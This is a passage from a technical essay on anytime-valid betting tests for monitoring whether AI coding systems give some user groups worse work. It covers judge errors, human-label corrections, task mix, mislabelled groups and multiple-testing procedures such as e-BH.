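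A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of which version. If b is the earlier version's score on a new prompt and b′ is the current model's, wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The tolerance ε limits the average difference, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any permitted network could find between the two versions. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The network's outputs must stay between −½ and ½, so for yes-or-no scores the average difference can't exceed the difference in failure rates. A tolerance of 0.02 would therefore allow the failure rates to differ by two percentage points, and possibly more.

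The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, which newer models have since replaced. In the experiments with no tolerance, Richter and colleagues removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, saved ten intermediate versions, and compared the toxicity of their responses with the original's. With up to 2,000 samples and α = 5%, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original. Larger changes needed fewer samples.

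They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks and varied the tolerance. The lowest value, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The highest, 0.076, was the distance between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less. At the low tolerances, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models in all 24 runs of 4,000 samples each. As the tolerance approached a model's true distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should. One set of tasks, which combined describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, made the model more toxic than the version tuned to refuse less.

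Richter and colleagues set the tolerance for a translation test at 0.0072, the change caused by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts. The test distinguished Llama 3 from the multilingual model Aya 23 8B in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. With larger versions of the two models and a tolerance of 0.0604, it found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples.

False positives were rare when both sets of responses came from the same model. The rates were 4.2% for Llama 3 and zero for Gemma and Mistral, in 24 runs each. One of the fine-tuned versions had a rate of 8%. In the tolerance experiment, one model produced three false positives in 24 runs, or 12.5%, at two settings. This is compatible with a valid 5% test, because a test with a 5% false positive rate has about a 12% chance of producing three or more in 24 runs. Richter and colleagues put the chance at no more than 8.6%,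 which is the probability of exactly three.

The experiments also have too few runs to confirm the guarantee closely. Richter and colleagues checked an ordinary test repeatedly and present its false-positive rates of 8.3%, zero and 8.3% as evidence of inflation. But 8.3% is two runs out of 24, and a valid 5% test would produce at least two false positives in 24 runs about a third of the time, so the stronger case against repeated checking is theoretical.

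The tolerance is also harder to set than a gap in percentage points. Richter and colleagues estimate the distance with a trained network, and for two of the heavily altered models the estimate was still rising when they had used the whole dataset. If the estimate for an acceptable change is too low, the test will eventually flag that change. Richter and colleagues also state that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger.

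Comparing a system with its earlier version can show that the target group's code got worse after an update, but not that the gap widened, because everyone else's code may have got worse too. To check for a wider gap, a monitor can run both versions on matched prompts for both groups and bet on whether the target group's failure rate rose by more than the comparison group's.

### Ignoring changes that affect everyone equally

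Xu studies how to separate these two kinds of change in models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so the model's predictions are too low for almost everyone. This doesn't mean that the model has become worse at telling borrowers apart. If θ is the model's predicted log-odds for a loan, Xu writes the true log-odds of early repayment in month t as

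αₜ + βₜθ

The intercept αₜ (not the test's level α) shifts every loan's log-odds by the same amount. The slope βₜ measures how strongly the outcomes follow the model's scores.

To remove the intercept, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and models only which loans were repaid early. If there were 300, αₜ contributes the same factor to the probability of every possible set of 300 loans, so the factor cancels. The resulting conditional probability depends only on the slope. Its ratio under two different slopes is a valid multiplier for a bet, whatever happened to the overall level that month.

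A monitor of two groups can use the same idea. Suppose that in one week the target group receives 100 responses and the comparison group receives 900, and 200 of the 1,000 are flawed. About 20 of the flaws should fall in the target group if the system treats the groups equally, and about 27 if the odds ratio is 1.59, as in the running example. If a bad update doubled the total to 400 flaws, equal treatment would put about 40 in the target group, so the update alone would produce no evidence of a gap. Discarding pairs with two flaws or none applies the same method to two responses at a time instead of a week's worth.

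Xu tested the method on data about 1.3 million American mortgages from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders. Xu retrained some of the monitored models every January and left the others unchanged. One monitor multiplied the evidence about the slope from a fixed starting date. Another started a new product every month and added the products together, as Shiryaev-Roberts does. From 2004 to 2015, the first monitor raised an alarm on one of six models, in May 2007. The second raised an alarm on the same model 17 months earlier, and on two others that the first never flagged.

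However, both versions used a threshold of 20, which guarantees an average of only 20 months between false alarms for the restarted version. In about half of simulations with the slope exactly at the edge of the tolerance, the restarted version raised a false alarm within 144 months. When Xu raised its thresholds to cut that rate to about 5%, two of the three alarms remained. The preregistered plan had named the restarted version as the main test, and Xu switched to the fixed-start version only after seeing the results.

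On later data, from 2016 to 2025, a monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained model and one frozen in 2015. Neither version of the slope test raised an alarm. Xu's rule of comparing confidence sequences from different starting months showed that the frozen model's slope had fallen by April 2018. The results are compatible because the slope test checks whether the slope is below a tolerated minimum, whereas Xu's rule checks for any change.

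Ignoring the overall level makes detection slower. In a simulation where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55, the restarted test took a median of 45 months to detect the change, while a CUSUM on the model's scores took 16. But when only the overall level changed, the CUSUM raised an alarm in about 81% of runs and the restarted test in none.

"Equally" in Xu's model also means an equal shift in log-odds. Suppose an update raises the comparison group's failure rate from 19% to 40%. An equal shift would raise the target group's rate from 27.2% to 51.5%. The odds ratio would stay at 1.59, so a monitor with a tolerance for the odds ratio would not detect the change, although the gap would have grown from 8.2 to 11.5 percentage points. If the people running the monitor care about how many more flawed responses the target group receives, they should set the tolerance in percentage points and accept that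 a general decline in quality can push the gap past it.

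## Where scores, group labels and task mix break the guarantee

The level α limits only the false alarms that arise by chance. For the betting test, this limit requires that when the system treats the groups equally, the two scores in the next pair have the same expected value, given everything seen so far. Chugg and colleagues state this condition as their null hypothesis. Real data can break it even when the system is fair, for instance because the judge is stricter with one group or one group asks for harder work. More data doesn't remove these systematic differences, because it averages out only chance variation. A test that is certain to detect any lasting difference in scores will eventually report a systematic one as a quality gap.

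### How judge errors distort the gap

Two numbers describe a judge of yes-or-no quality. Sensitivity is the share of flawed responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. In a group with true failure rate p, the judge flags a share

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The table applies this to the running example and gives the average number of pairs that a betting test with the best stake needs to raise an alarm.

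| System and judge | Flagged, target group | Flagged, comparison group | Measured gap | Pairs to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap of 8.2 points, perfect judge | 27.2% | 19.0% | 8.2 points | 317 |
| Same gap, 91% sensitivity and specificity | 31.3% | 24.6% | 6.7 | 534 |
| Same gap, 20% sensitivity, no false positives | 5.4% | 3.8% | 1.6 | 1,950 |
| No gap, false-positive rates of 12% and 9% | 27.0% | 24.6% | 2.4 | 3,900 |

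In the second row, the errors make the test take about 1.7 times as long but cause no extra false alarms, because a fair system would still have equal flagged rates. The third row is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a judge of AI agents handling real transactions found only about a fifth of the problem patterns. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and a betting-based test can't gather evidence of a gap from scores like those.

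The guarantee fails in the last row. Both groups have a true failure rate of 19%, and the judge detects 91% of flaws in each, but it wrongly flags 12% of the target group's sound responses and 9% of the comparison group's. A betting test that spreads its initial wealth over stakes from 0 to 0.5 would falsely report a quality gap after about 6,900 pairs.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule that the measured gap between two groups differs from the true gap by the difference between the scorer's signed errors in those groups. The signed error in a group is the share of all its responses that the scorer wrongly flags minus the share it wrongly passes. Crayton compared prompts rather than groups of users. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer recorded whether they made unsupported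 claims. Over 288 responses the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With so few responses per prompt, that spread could be due to chance.

A second check compared the scorer with a reference model on 300 matched cases. Prompts expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over neutral prompts according to the scorer's ratings, but by 2.3 points according to the reference model's, with an interval that included zero. Because the reference was not a human, the study shows that the two automatic raters disagreed but not which one was right.

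CrowdStrike reports 91% accuracy for its judge, but this figure does not measure differences between groups. To distinguish false-positive rates of 9% and 12% with 80% power, a monitor would need human labels for about 1,600 sound responses per group. If 19% of responses fail, humans would have to label about 2,000 per group to find that many sound ones. That is over six times as many as the test itself would need if humans did all the scoring.

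Hiding the group from the judge is cheaper and removes one source of unequal errors, but others can remain because the code may mention the customer or differ in style between groups. Adding more copies of the same judge helps little, because the copies mostly make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models.

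### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

The classical correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, reverses the formula for the flagged share:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled responses. Correcting a gap requires separate estimates for each group. Applying the comparison group's 9% false-positive rate to both groups in the last row of the table would enlarge the false gap from 2.4 to 3.0 points.

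Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between models. On one subject of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a calibration shared between two models gave a confidently negative estimate of their accuracy difference when the true difference was positive. Separate calibrations avoid this bias but can give very imprecise estimates. Crayton had 48 labelled responses per prompt, and the corrected difference for one pair of prompts was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

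Many intervals that combine model scores with selected labels are also valid only for a single look at the data, as *CELEUS* (2026) notes.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, build the correction into the bet itself. The judge scores every pair, and a random draw decides whether a human scores it too, with a probability π that the monitor knows. Let v̂ be the difference between the judge's two scores and v the difference between the human's. If no human scores the pair, wealth is multiplied by 1 + λv̂. If a human does, it is multiplied by

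1 + λ(v̂ + (v − v̂)/π)

Suppose π is 10%, λ is 0.04 and the judge flags only the target group's response. Without a human check, the multiplier is 1.04. If a human checks the pair and finds neither response flawed, the corrected difference is 1 − 10 = −9 and the multiplier is 0.64. The correction weights the judge's mistake by ten because humans check only one pair in ten. Averaged over the random choice of whether to check the pair, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 1, the same as with human scores alone.

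The bet is therefore fair whenever the human scores are fair, no matter how biased the judge is, even if it is stricter with one group or changes halfway through. The monitor may also retrain the judge and alter π during the test, as long as it uses only past data. But the test now measures quality by human scores, so a human rater who is harsher on one group brings back the original problem. Raters should therefore not know which group a response was for.

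In the running example, with the 91% judge and human checks on 10% of pairs, the best stake is about 0.04 and the test takes about 1,800 pairs on average. Humans score about 180 of them, 43% fewer than the 317 they would score if they checked every pair. Checking a smaller share would barely reduce the human work, since the number of checked pairs never falls below about 170. But in live traffic, 1,800 pairs take almost six times as long to collect as 317, so the method suits a monitor with plenty of traffic and few experts.

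Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a correction of this kind saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, they found even smaller savings.

Choosing which pairs to check can help, but rarely checking those on which the judge is confident can slow the test. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain why in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. Wealth must stay nonnegative whatever the human finds. If a confident judge flags only the target group's response and the human flags only the other one, the judge's difference is wrong by 2, and the formula divides that error by π. With π = 1% for such a pair, the stake can't exceed 0.5%, and the running example would take at least 7,000 pairs even if the judge never made this mistake.

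SOLD gives each item a labelling probability at least proportional to how far the human result could fall below the judge's prediction. It compares two versions of a model, but its outcomes of 1, 0 and −1 have the same form as those from comparing a pair of groups. In its developers' experiments, SOLD needed fewer labels than every alternative. The usual rule of labelling mainly where the judge is unsure needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD draws from a fixed pool of prompts that the judge has already scored, so it suits matched prompts better than live traffic.

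*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to produce confidence sequences for an average human score without assuming that the model judges are unbiased. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. These counts are for estimating one average, whereas a gap between groups involves two. The method also assumes that requests are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, conditions that live traffic rarely meets.

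### When the judge changes

A judge is often a model run by another company, which may update it without notice. The two-group bet stays fair if the new version is stricter with everyone, as it does when the system's own failure rate changes for everyone. But if the new version is stricter only with the target group's code, the scores will look as if a gap had just opened.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of responses with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge score them again at regular intervals. The responses never change, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. A second betting test tracks the difference between the judge's scores and the human labels. If this second test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set window afterwards, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

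In Li's experiments, the anchors detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs, and the monitor never attributed the judge's change to the system. When a stricter scoring prompt distorted the main test, the monitor correctly attributed the distortion to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A z-test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. However, if the system gets worse at about the same time as the judge changes, Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge alone.

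Li monitors one average. Monitoring a quality gap would require anchors that include responses to both groups, and the second test would have to check whether the judge's error had changed more for one group than the other.

### When the groups ask for different things

Differences in the tasks each group brings can explain the whole gap in the running example. Suppose the system writes flawed code for 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, regardless of which group the user is in. If 30% of the comparison group's tasks and 57% of the target group's tasks are hard, their failure rates are 19% and about 27.2%. A test on live traffic would correctly detect this difference in averages after about 317 pairs, even though the system treats both groups identically.

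The task mix can also hide a gap. If the system failed the target group 8.2 percentage points more often at each level of difficulty, but only 3% of that group's tasks were hard, the two groups' overall failure rates would be almost equal.

**Stratification** sorts requests by type and forms pairs only within a type. If the system treats the groups equally on each type, every pair is fair, even if the mix changes from week to week. In the example, the groups' mixes overlap by 73%, so with equal traffic about 27% of each group's responses would go unpaired. Stratification can also reveal local problems. In Li's simulations, a stratified monitor detected a mild drop confined to one topic, which a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

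The task types have to capture differences in difficulty between the groups. Suppose the target group's "hard" tasks are harder than the comparison group's, so that a fair system fails on 45% of them instead of 40%. About 41% of the stratified pairs are hard, which leaves a false gap of two percentage points. Finer types reduce this error but leave fewer pairs in each. The monitor should also define the types from the request, never from the response. If it sorted tasks by the length of the code and the system wrote longer, buggier code for the target group, stratification would hide part of the gap.

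Someone also has to decide which differences are legitimate reasons for a gap. Programming language is probably one. The fluency of the prompt is harder to classify, because adjusting for it would remove the gap that a monitor for non-native speakers is meant to detect.

**Weighting** keeps every response. Here the weights must give both groups the same mix of tasks, whereas the weighted bet described earlier gave each group its own true mix. To match the comparison group, each hard task from the target group would count 0.52 times (0.30/0.573) and each easy one 1.64 times (0.70/0.427), which brings the target group's rate back to 19%. Unlike stratified pairs, the weights need updating when the mix changes, because they depend on each group's current task shares.

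Matched prompts avoid the problem, but the result is an average over tasks that the monitor chose. Suppose the gap is 20 points for database code and zero for everything else. A test set with 40% database tasks would show a gap of 8 points, but users who ask for database code 5% of the time would experience a gap of 1 point. Drawing the tasks from real requests reduces this mismatch.

Live traffic and matched prompts fail in different ways, so a monitor can use one to check the other. An alarm from stratified live traffic is a good reason to run matched prompts on the affected task types. If the gap disappears, two likely explanations are that the task types didn't capture differences in difficulty and that the cue in the prompts doesn't resemble the real users.

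### Wrong or missing group labels

Chugg and colleagues assume each person's group is known. A deployed system often has to infer the group from an address, a name or the language of the prompt, and law or company policy may forbid recording it.

Random errors in the labels shrink the gap. If a share u of the people labelled as the target group really belong to the comparison group, and a share w of those labelled as the comparison group really belong to the target group, then

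measured gap = (1 − u − w) × true gap

With 10% errors in each, the gap of 8.2 points shrinks to 6.6 and the average wait rises from 317 pairs to about 495. With 20% errors, the gap shrinks to 4.9 and the wait nearly triples.

Labelling errors shrink the measured gap most when the target group is small. Suppose the target group makes 1% of requests and a classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. The mislabelled 5% of the large group far outnumber the real members of the small one, so only 16% of the requests labelled "target" come from the target group. The measured gap shrinks to 1.3 points and takes about 11,000 pairs to detect.

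Random errors in group labels can't create a gap on a fair system, since mixing two groups with the same failure rate leaves the rate unchanged. But they shrink the observed gap when there is a real one, which makes it easier to certify that the gap is small. With 10% errors in each group, a true gap of 2.4 points appears as 1.9, just inside a tolerance of 2. An operator who wants such a certificate should therefore divide the ends of the confidence interval by 1 − u − w, or by the smallest plausible value of that factor.

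Label errors that depend on the request are more dangerous. If a classifier infers that a user is a non-native speaker from short or vague prompts, it will also give that label to requests that any system handles badly, and a fair system will appear to have a gap. The same can happen if users reveal their group only when they complain. The monitor should finalize each label before the judge scores the response, so that the score can't influence the label.

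Matched prompts don't need group labels because whoever runs the monitor writes the group cue into each prompt. When the law bars collecting data on group membership, they may be the only practical option. But they can't show how many real users the gap affects.

### Several requests from one user

The guarantee allows the failure rate to depend on past results, provided it does so equally for both groups. Repeated requests from one user break this condition. If a user in the target group has an unusually difficult project, it will produce several flawed responses in a row, and after the first few, the target group's response in the next pair is more likely to be flawed than the other group's.

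In an extreme case, both groups have a failure rate of 19%, every user sends ten similar requests, and the responses to a user are either all flawed or all sound. The monitor pairs the requests of one target-group user with those of one comparison-group user and stakes 0.23 on each pair of requests. If only the target-group user receives flawed responses, wealth grows by a factor of 1.23¹⁰, or 7.9, and two such pairs of users are enough to trigger an alarm. On average, each pair of users multiplies wealth by 1.9 instead of 1. This fair system has a more than 60% chance of eventually triggering an alarm.

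The remedy is to treat each user as one observation. The monitor can use one response per user, or average each user's responses and bet on the difference between two users' averages. If a user's responses are perfectly correlated, ten of them carry only as much information as one, but the loss is usually smaller. With a correlation of 0.1, ten responses carry about as much information as five independent ones. An organization whose employees share a codebase may need to count as a single user.

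Repeated test prompts are less of a problem. CrowdStrike sent each task five times, and a difficult task produces flaws repeatedly, but for both groups. If the null hypothesis is that the cue makes no difference on any task, the bet on every pair remains fair. If the null hypothesis instead allows an average gap across tasks up to some tolerance, the order of the tasks matters. Five consecutive runs of a task on which the target group does badly would be an unfair bet, even if other tasks offset the gap. Drawing the task for each pair at random from the whole set, with replacement, makes the bet fair again.

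### Late and missing outcomes

A judge can score code at once, but some failures are discovered only later, for example when an attacker exploits a vulnerability. Delays that differ between groups create false gaps, while a delay that is the same for everyone only postpones the alarm. Suppose both groups have a true failure rate of 19%, but after a month people have found 60% of the flaws in the target group's code and only 40% of those in the comparison group's, perhaps because the target group is attacked more often. The recorded rates would be 11.4% and 7.6%, and a test on them would raise a false alarm after about 720 pairs.

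Waiting a fixed period, such as 90 days, before scoring each response removes differences in how quickly people find flaws in each group's responses, but only if they find nearly all flaws within that period. Otherwise, someone has to inspect a random sample of responses from both groups equally thoroughly. Ratings that users volunteer have a similar weakness, because the groups may leave them at different rates. The weighted bet could correct for this if the operator knew each user's probability of leaving a rating, but operators usually don't.

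Refusals are another kind of missing outcome, because a refused request produces no code to inspect. Suppose a system refuses 45% of a group's requests, as R1 did for Falun Gong, and 27.2% of the code it does write is flawed. The group's failure rate is then 15% if refusals count as sound responses and 60% if they count as failures. Leaving refusals out gives 27.2%, which describes only the requests the system answered. The people running the monitor have to decide how to count refusals before they see the data.

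While a monitor waits for outcomes, it can track early signals, such as shifts in the model's inputs and scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which were fraudulent. Together, the signals detected every change that altered the inputs, but they missed changes in which the same inputs began to lead to different outcomes. No method that uses only the inputs could have detected those. A quality gap can open this way when an update makes the code worse for one group while that group's requests stay the same.

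Solozobov describes the framework as a way to judge whether the available evidence is good enough to act on, not as a new detection method, and mentions anytime-valid inference as a possible tool. Prediction-powered e-values are one way to combine the two. The early signal replaces the judge, and a random sample of late outcomes replaces the human labels. The monitor would update the wealth with each pair only after its follow-up period ends, using a stake fixed before the outcome was known. That protects against a misleading signal, but no alarm can come until the first outcomes arrive.

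## Monitoring many groups and several measures at once

Anytime-valid tests limit false alarms from checking one comparison repeatedly, but not from making many comparisons. Suppose a monitor runs a separate betting test at the 5% level for each of 120 target groups, and the system treats them all fairly. Each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the monitor can expect up to six. If the tests are independent, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Following three measures per group, such as security, correctness and refusals, would mean 360 tests and up to 18 expected false alarms.

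### Dividing α among the tests

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for each of K tests from 1/α to K/α. The chance of any false alarm is then at most α, even if the tests depend on each other. With 120 groups and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 2,400.

The wait for detection grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so raising the threshold from 20 to 2,400 makes the wait only about 2.6 times as long (the natural logarithms are 3.0 and 7.8). The table gives the average wait for the 8.2-point gap in the running example, with the best stake.

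| Number of tests | Threshold | Average pairs to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 317 |
| 10 | 200 | 560 |
| 120 | 2,400 | 823 |
| 360 | 7,200 | 939 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 1,291 |

The shares of α don't have to be equal. A monitor who suspects ten groups could reserve half of α for them. The average wait for those ten would fall to about 630 pairs, while the wait for the other 110 would rise only to about 890. After an alarm, the monitor can also divide the flagged group's share among the rest, which is called the Holm correction. With equal shares, the threshold for the remaining 119 groups would be 2,380.

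Detection speed also depends on which groups are compared. To test whether several groups all receive work of equal quality, Chugg and colleagues compare each group with the next one in a list, which takes J tests for J + 1 groups. This will eventually detect any lasting difference, but it can be slow. If five groups had failure rates of 19%, 21%, 23%, 25% and 27.2%, each test between neighbouring groups would need about 7,000 pairs or more. Comparing each of the other four groups with the first also takes four tests, and would detect the gap between 19% and 27.2% after about 460 pairs.

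### Averaging e-values to test for any gap

Sometimes the monitor only needs to know whether any group receives worse work. It can test this by averaging the groups' wealths and applying the usual threshold of 20, as with a list of task types. *E-values* (2019) notes that averaging is valid even when the e-values are dependent. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vovk and Wang proved that, under arbitrary dependence, no other method that treats all the e-values alike can improve on averaging, apart from mixing the average with the constant 1.

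With 120 groups, the average wealth reaches 20 when the total reaches 2,400. Averaging is therefore never slower than running 120 separate tests, and it is faster when several groups have gaps. If ten groups had the gap in the running example, a wealth of 240 in each would be enough, which takes about 580 pairs. But the alarm doesn't show which groups have gaps.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows why a joint test can be useful. The study compared nine contrasts between groups in responses from the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. No single change remained significant after a Holm correction in the name-level analysis, so the evidence for a change comes from the joint pattern and the results for individual calls.

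Multiplying the wealths would be more powerful than averaging them if many groups had small gaps. If ten groups each have a wealth of 1.5, the average is 1.5 but the product is 58. But multiplication isn't valid if the ten tests share the same comparison-group responses, because a sound comparison response raises the expected wealth in all ten tests at once. If every group had a failure rate of 19% and each bet used a stake of 0.229, each round would multiply the expected product by about 1.26 instead of 1.

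### Limiting the share of false alarms with e-BH

A company that watches 120 groups may accept a few false alarms if most of its alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among those raised, counted as zero if there are none. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduce a procedure called e-BH that keeps this rate at or below α. The monitor sorts the K wealths from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th wealth is at least

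K/(αk)

It then raises an alarm for the k groups with the largest wealths. With five groups and α = 5%, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20.

| Group | Wealth | Threshold at this rank | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | No |
| B | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 35 | 33.3 | Yes |
| D | 12 | 25 | No |
| E | 0.4 | 20 | No |

C, in third place, is the lowest-ranked group to meet its threshold, so e-BH flags A, B and C. A misses its threshold but is still flagged because its wealth exceeds C's. Dividing α equally among the groups would require a wealth of 100 for each, and no group would be flagged.

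The proof uses the fact that if e-BH flags R groups, each of them has a wealth of at least K/(αR). Each false alarm adds 1/R to the share of false alarms, and 1/R is at most α/K times the wealth of the group falsely flagged. The share is therefore at most α/K times the total wealth of the fair groups. There are at most K fair groups, each with an expected wealth of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. The proof does not require the groups to be independent.

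The older Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which e-BH adapts, uses p-values and needs a condition on how they depend on each other. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure to flag subgroups in a fixed sample, and *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) also flags subgroups from a single set of held-out data. These methods suit a one-off audit but not repeated testing as data accumulate.

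Xu, Solari and colleagues improve e-BH by also using the average wealth of every possible subset of groups. Their version never flags fewer groups than e-BH and often flags more. In the example, it would also flag D, whose wealth is only 12, because the guarantee applies to the list as a whole and the evidence against the other three groups is strong.

The main drawback of limiting the false discovery rate is that a regulator who picks one group from a list of 20 can't claim that this particular alarm had at most a 5% chance of being false. Dividing α is the safer choice for a public accusation about one group, while e-BH suits a company deciding which groups to investigate.

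With several measures, the monitor can average each group's wealth across the measures and apply e-BH to the averages. A flag means that the group appears to receive worse work on at least one measure. If the monitor drops some groups after seeing their results, Wang and Ramdas reduce the level in proportion to the share of groups kept. For example, a monitor that keeps two groups out of five at α = 5% runs e-BH on those two at 2%.

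### When the stopping time depends on other groups

e-BH works under any dependence if the monitor applies it on a date fixed in advance. A date chosen in the light of the data needs more care, as Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, explain. Each group's bets must be fair given everything the monitor has seen about all the groups. Correlated results that arrive together are harmless, but one group's results must not reveal another's future.

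The counterexample has two streams of fair coin tosses, and the second always shows the first stream's next toss. Someone betting on the first stream can look at the second and continue only when the next bet will win. After at most two bets, their expected wealth is 1.25 instead of 1.

This could happen in a quality monitor that reuses comparison responses. Suppose the judge scores a comparison response on Monday for a test of group A, and the monitor plans to reuse it on Friday for group B. If the response is flawed, group B's bet on Friday can't win, so stopping on Thursday avoids a possible loss. Settling all the bets on a shared response at the same time removes the problem.

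In the worst case, the false discovery rate could be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the intended level. For 120 groups, this factor is about 5.4, so a 5% limit could become 27%. Averaging has the same weakness. Dividing α avoids it if each group's stakes depend only on that group's past results, because dividing α limits the chance that a group's wealth ever reaches its threshold, whatever the reason for stopping.

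Under e-BH, a group can also lose its flag as data arrive, even if its own evidence hasn't changed. In the example, if B's wealth fell to 45 and C's to 30, e-BH would no longer flag any group, including A. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that collecting more data should never cause a discovery to be lost. Using each group's highest wealth so far would prevent this, but they give an example with two dependent groups in which it raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08 times α.

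An adjuster restores the guarantee by shrinking the highest wealth, for instance to its square root minus 1. It also protects against information leaking between streams. But a single group would then need a wealth of about 5.8 million to reach an adjusted value of 2,400, which doubles the average wait in the running example to about 1,650 pairs. Simulations by Tavyrikov and colleagues also show an appreciable loss of power. With 200 correlated tests, the error rate of the unadjusted version stayed below α, so the worst cases may be rare in practice.

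### CrowdStrike's 121 configurations

The running example comes from one of CrowdStrike's 121 prompt configurations, each with 250 responses. If one configuration was the baseline without trigger words, there were 120 comparisons with that baseline.

On its own, a rise from 19% to 27.2% gives a z statistic of about 2.2 and a two-sided p-value of 0.03. Dividing 5% among 120 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to a p-value of about 0.0004, or a z of about 3.5. With a baseline of 19%, a configuration would need a failure rate of about 33% to reach that threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag the Tibet result only if at least 72 of the 120 comparisons had p-values of 0.03 or less. With failure rates of 19% and 27.2%, a betting test with the best stake would typically have a wealth of about 11 after 250 pairs, which is too low even for a single test.

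If the trigger words had no effect, one or two of the 120 configurations would be expected to exceed the baseline by 8.2 points or more. If the true rate were 19% everywhere, the highest observed rate would typically be about 25%. The 27.2% figure is therefore weak evidence if CrowdStrike chose it after seeing all the results. CrowdStrike mentions no correction for the number of comparisons.

These calculations again treat repeated runs of the same 50 tasks as independent. Comparing the configurations task by task would remove variation due to task difficulty and could strengthen the evidence. But if the trigger's effect varied between tasks, the 250 responses would be weaker evidence about coding tasks in general than responses to 250 separate tasks.

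Pooling the results for one trigger could give much stronger evidence. Suppose "based in Tibet" appeared in ten configurations, each with a matching configuration that left it out. That would give 2,500 responses on each side, and a gap of 8.2 points would have a z of about 6.9, well above the corrected threshold. The study also used only eight geopolitical triggers, so testing each one would require a z of only 2.7. CrowdStrike's broader claim about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong may therefore be sound even if the headline comparison is not, although the pooled responses would still come from only 50 tasks.

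A new experiment on the Tibet configuration alone would settle the matter with less data than a correction would require. Because the configuration is now chosen in advance, we can test it on fresh responses at the full 5% level, and 324 new pairs, the same number as in the earlier fixed test, would be enough.

### Groups that nobody named

A gap can also exist without showing up in any group on the monitor's list. Suppose women who are non-native speakers and men who are native speakers receive flawed code 27.2% of the time, while the other two combinations receive it 19% of the time. If the four combinations are equally common, women, men, native speakers and non-native speakers all receive flawed code 23.1% of the time. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) studies audits that look for such subgroups.

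Ten yes-or-no traits are enough to define about 59,000 groups, because a definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait. Dividing α among these groups would raise the average wait in the running example to about 1,480 pairs, less than five times the wait for one group. The shortage of data is a bigger problem, because a group defined by all ten traits makes up about one request in a thousand on average. Collecting 1,480 pairs for such a group would take about 1.5 million requests.

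Finding the worst-treated group is also computationally hard. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) explains that the task is equivalent to a learning problem researchers believe is intractable in general, except for very simple kinds of group. A poor search can miss a gap, but it can't cause extra false alarms if the monitor tests the group found on fresh data, with the usual threshold of 20.

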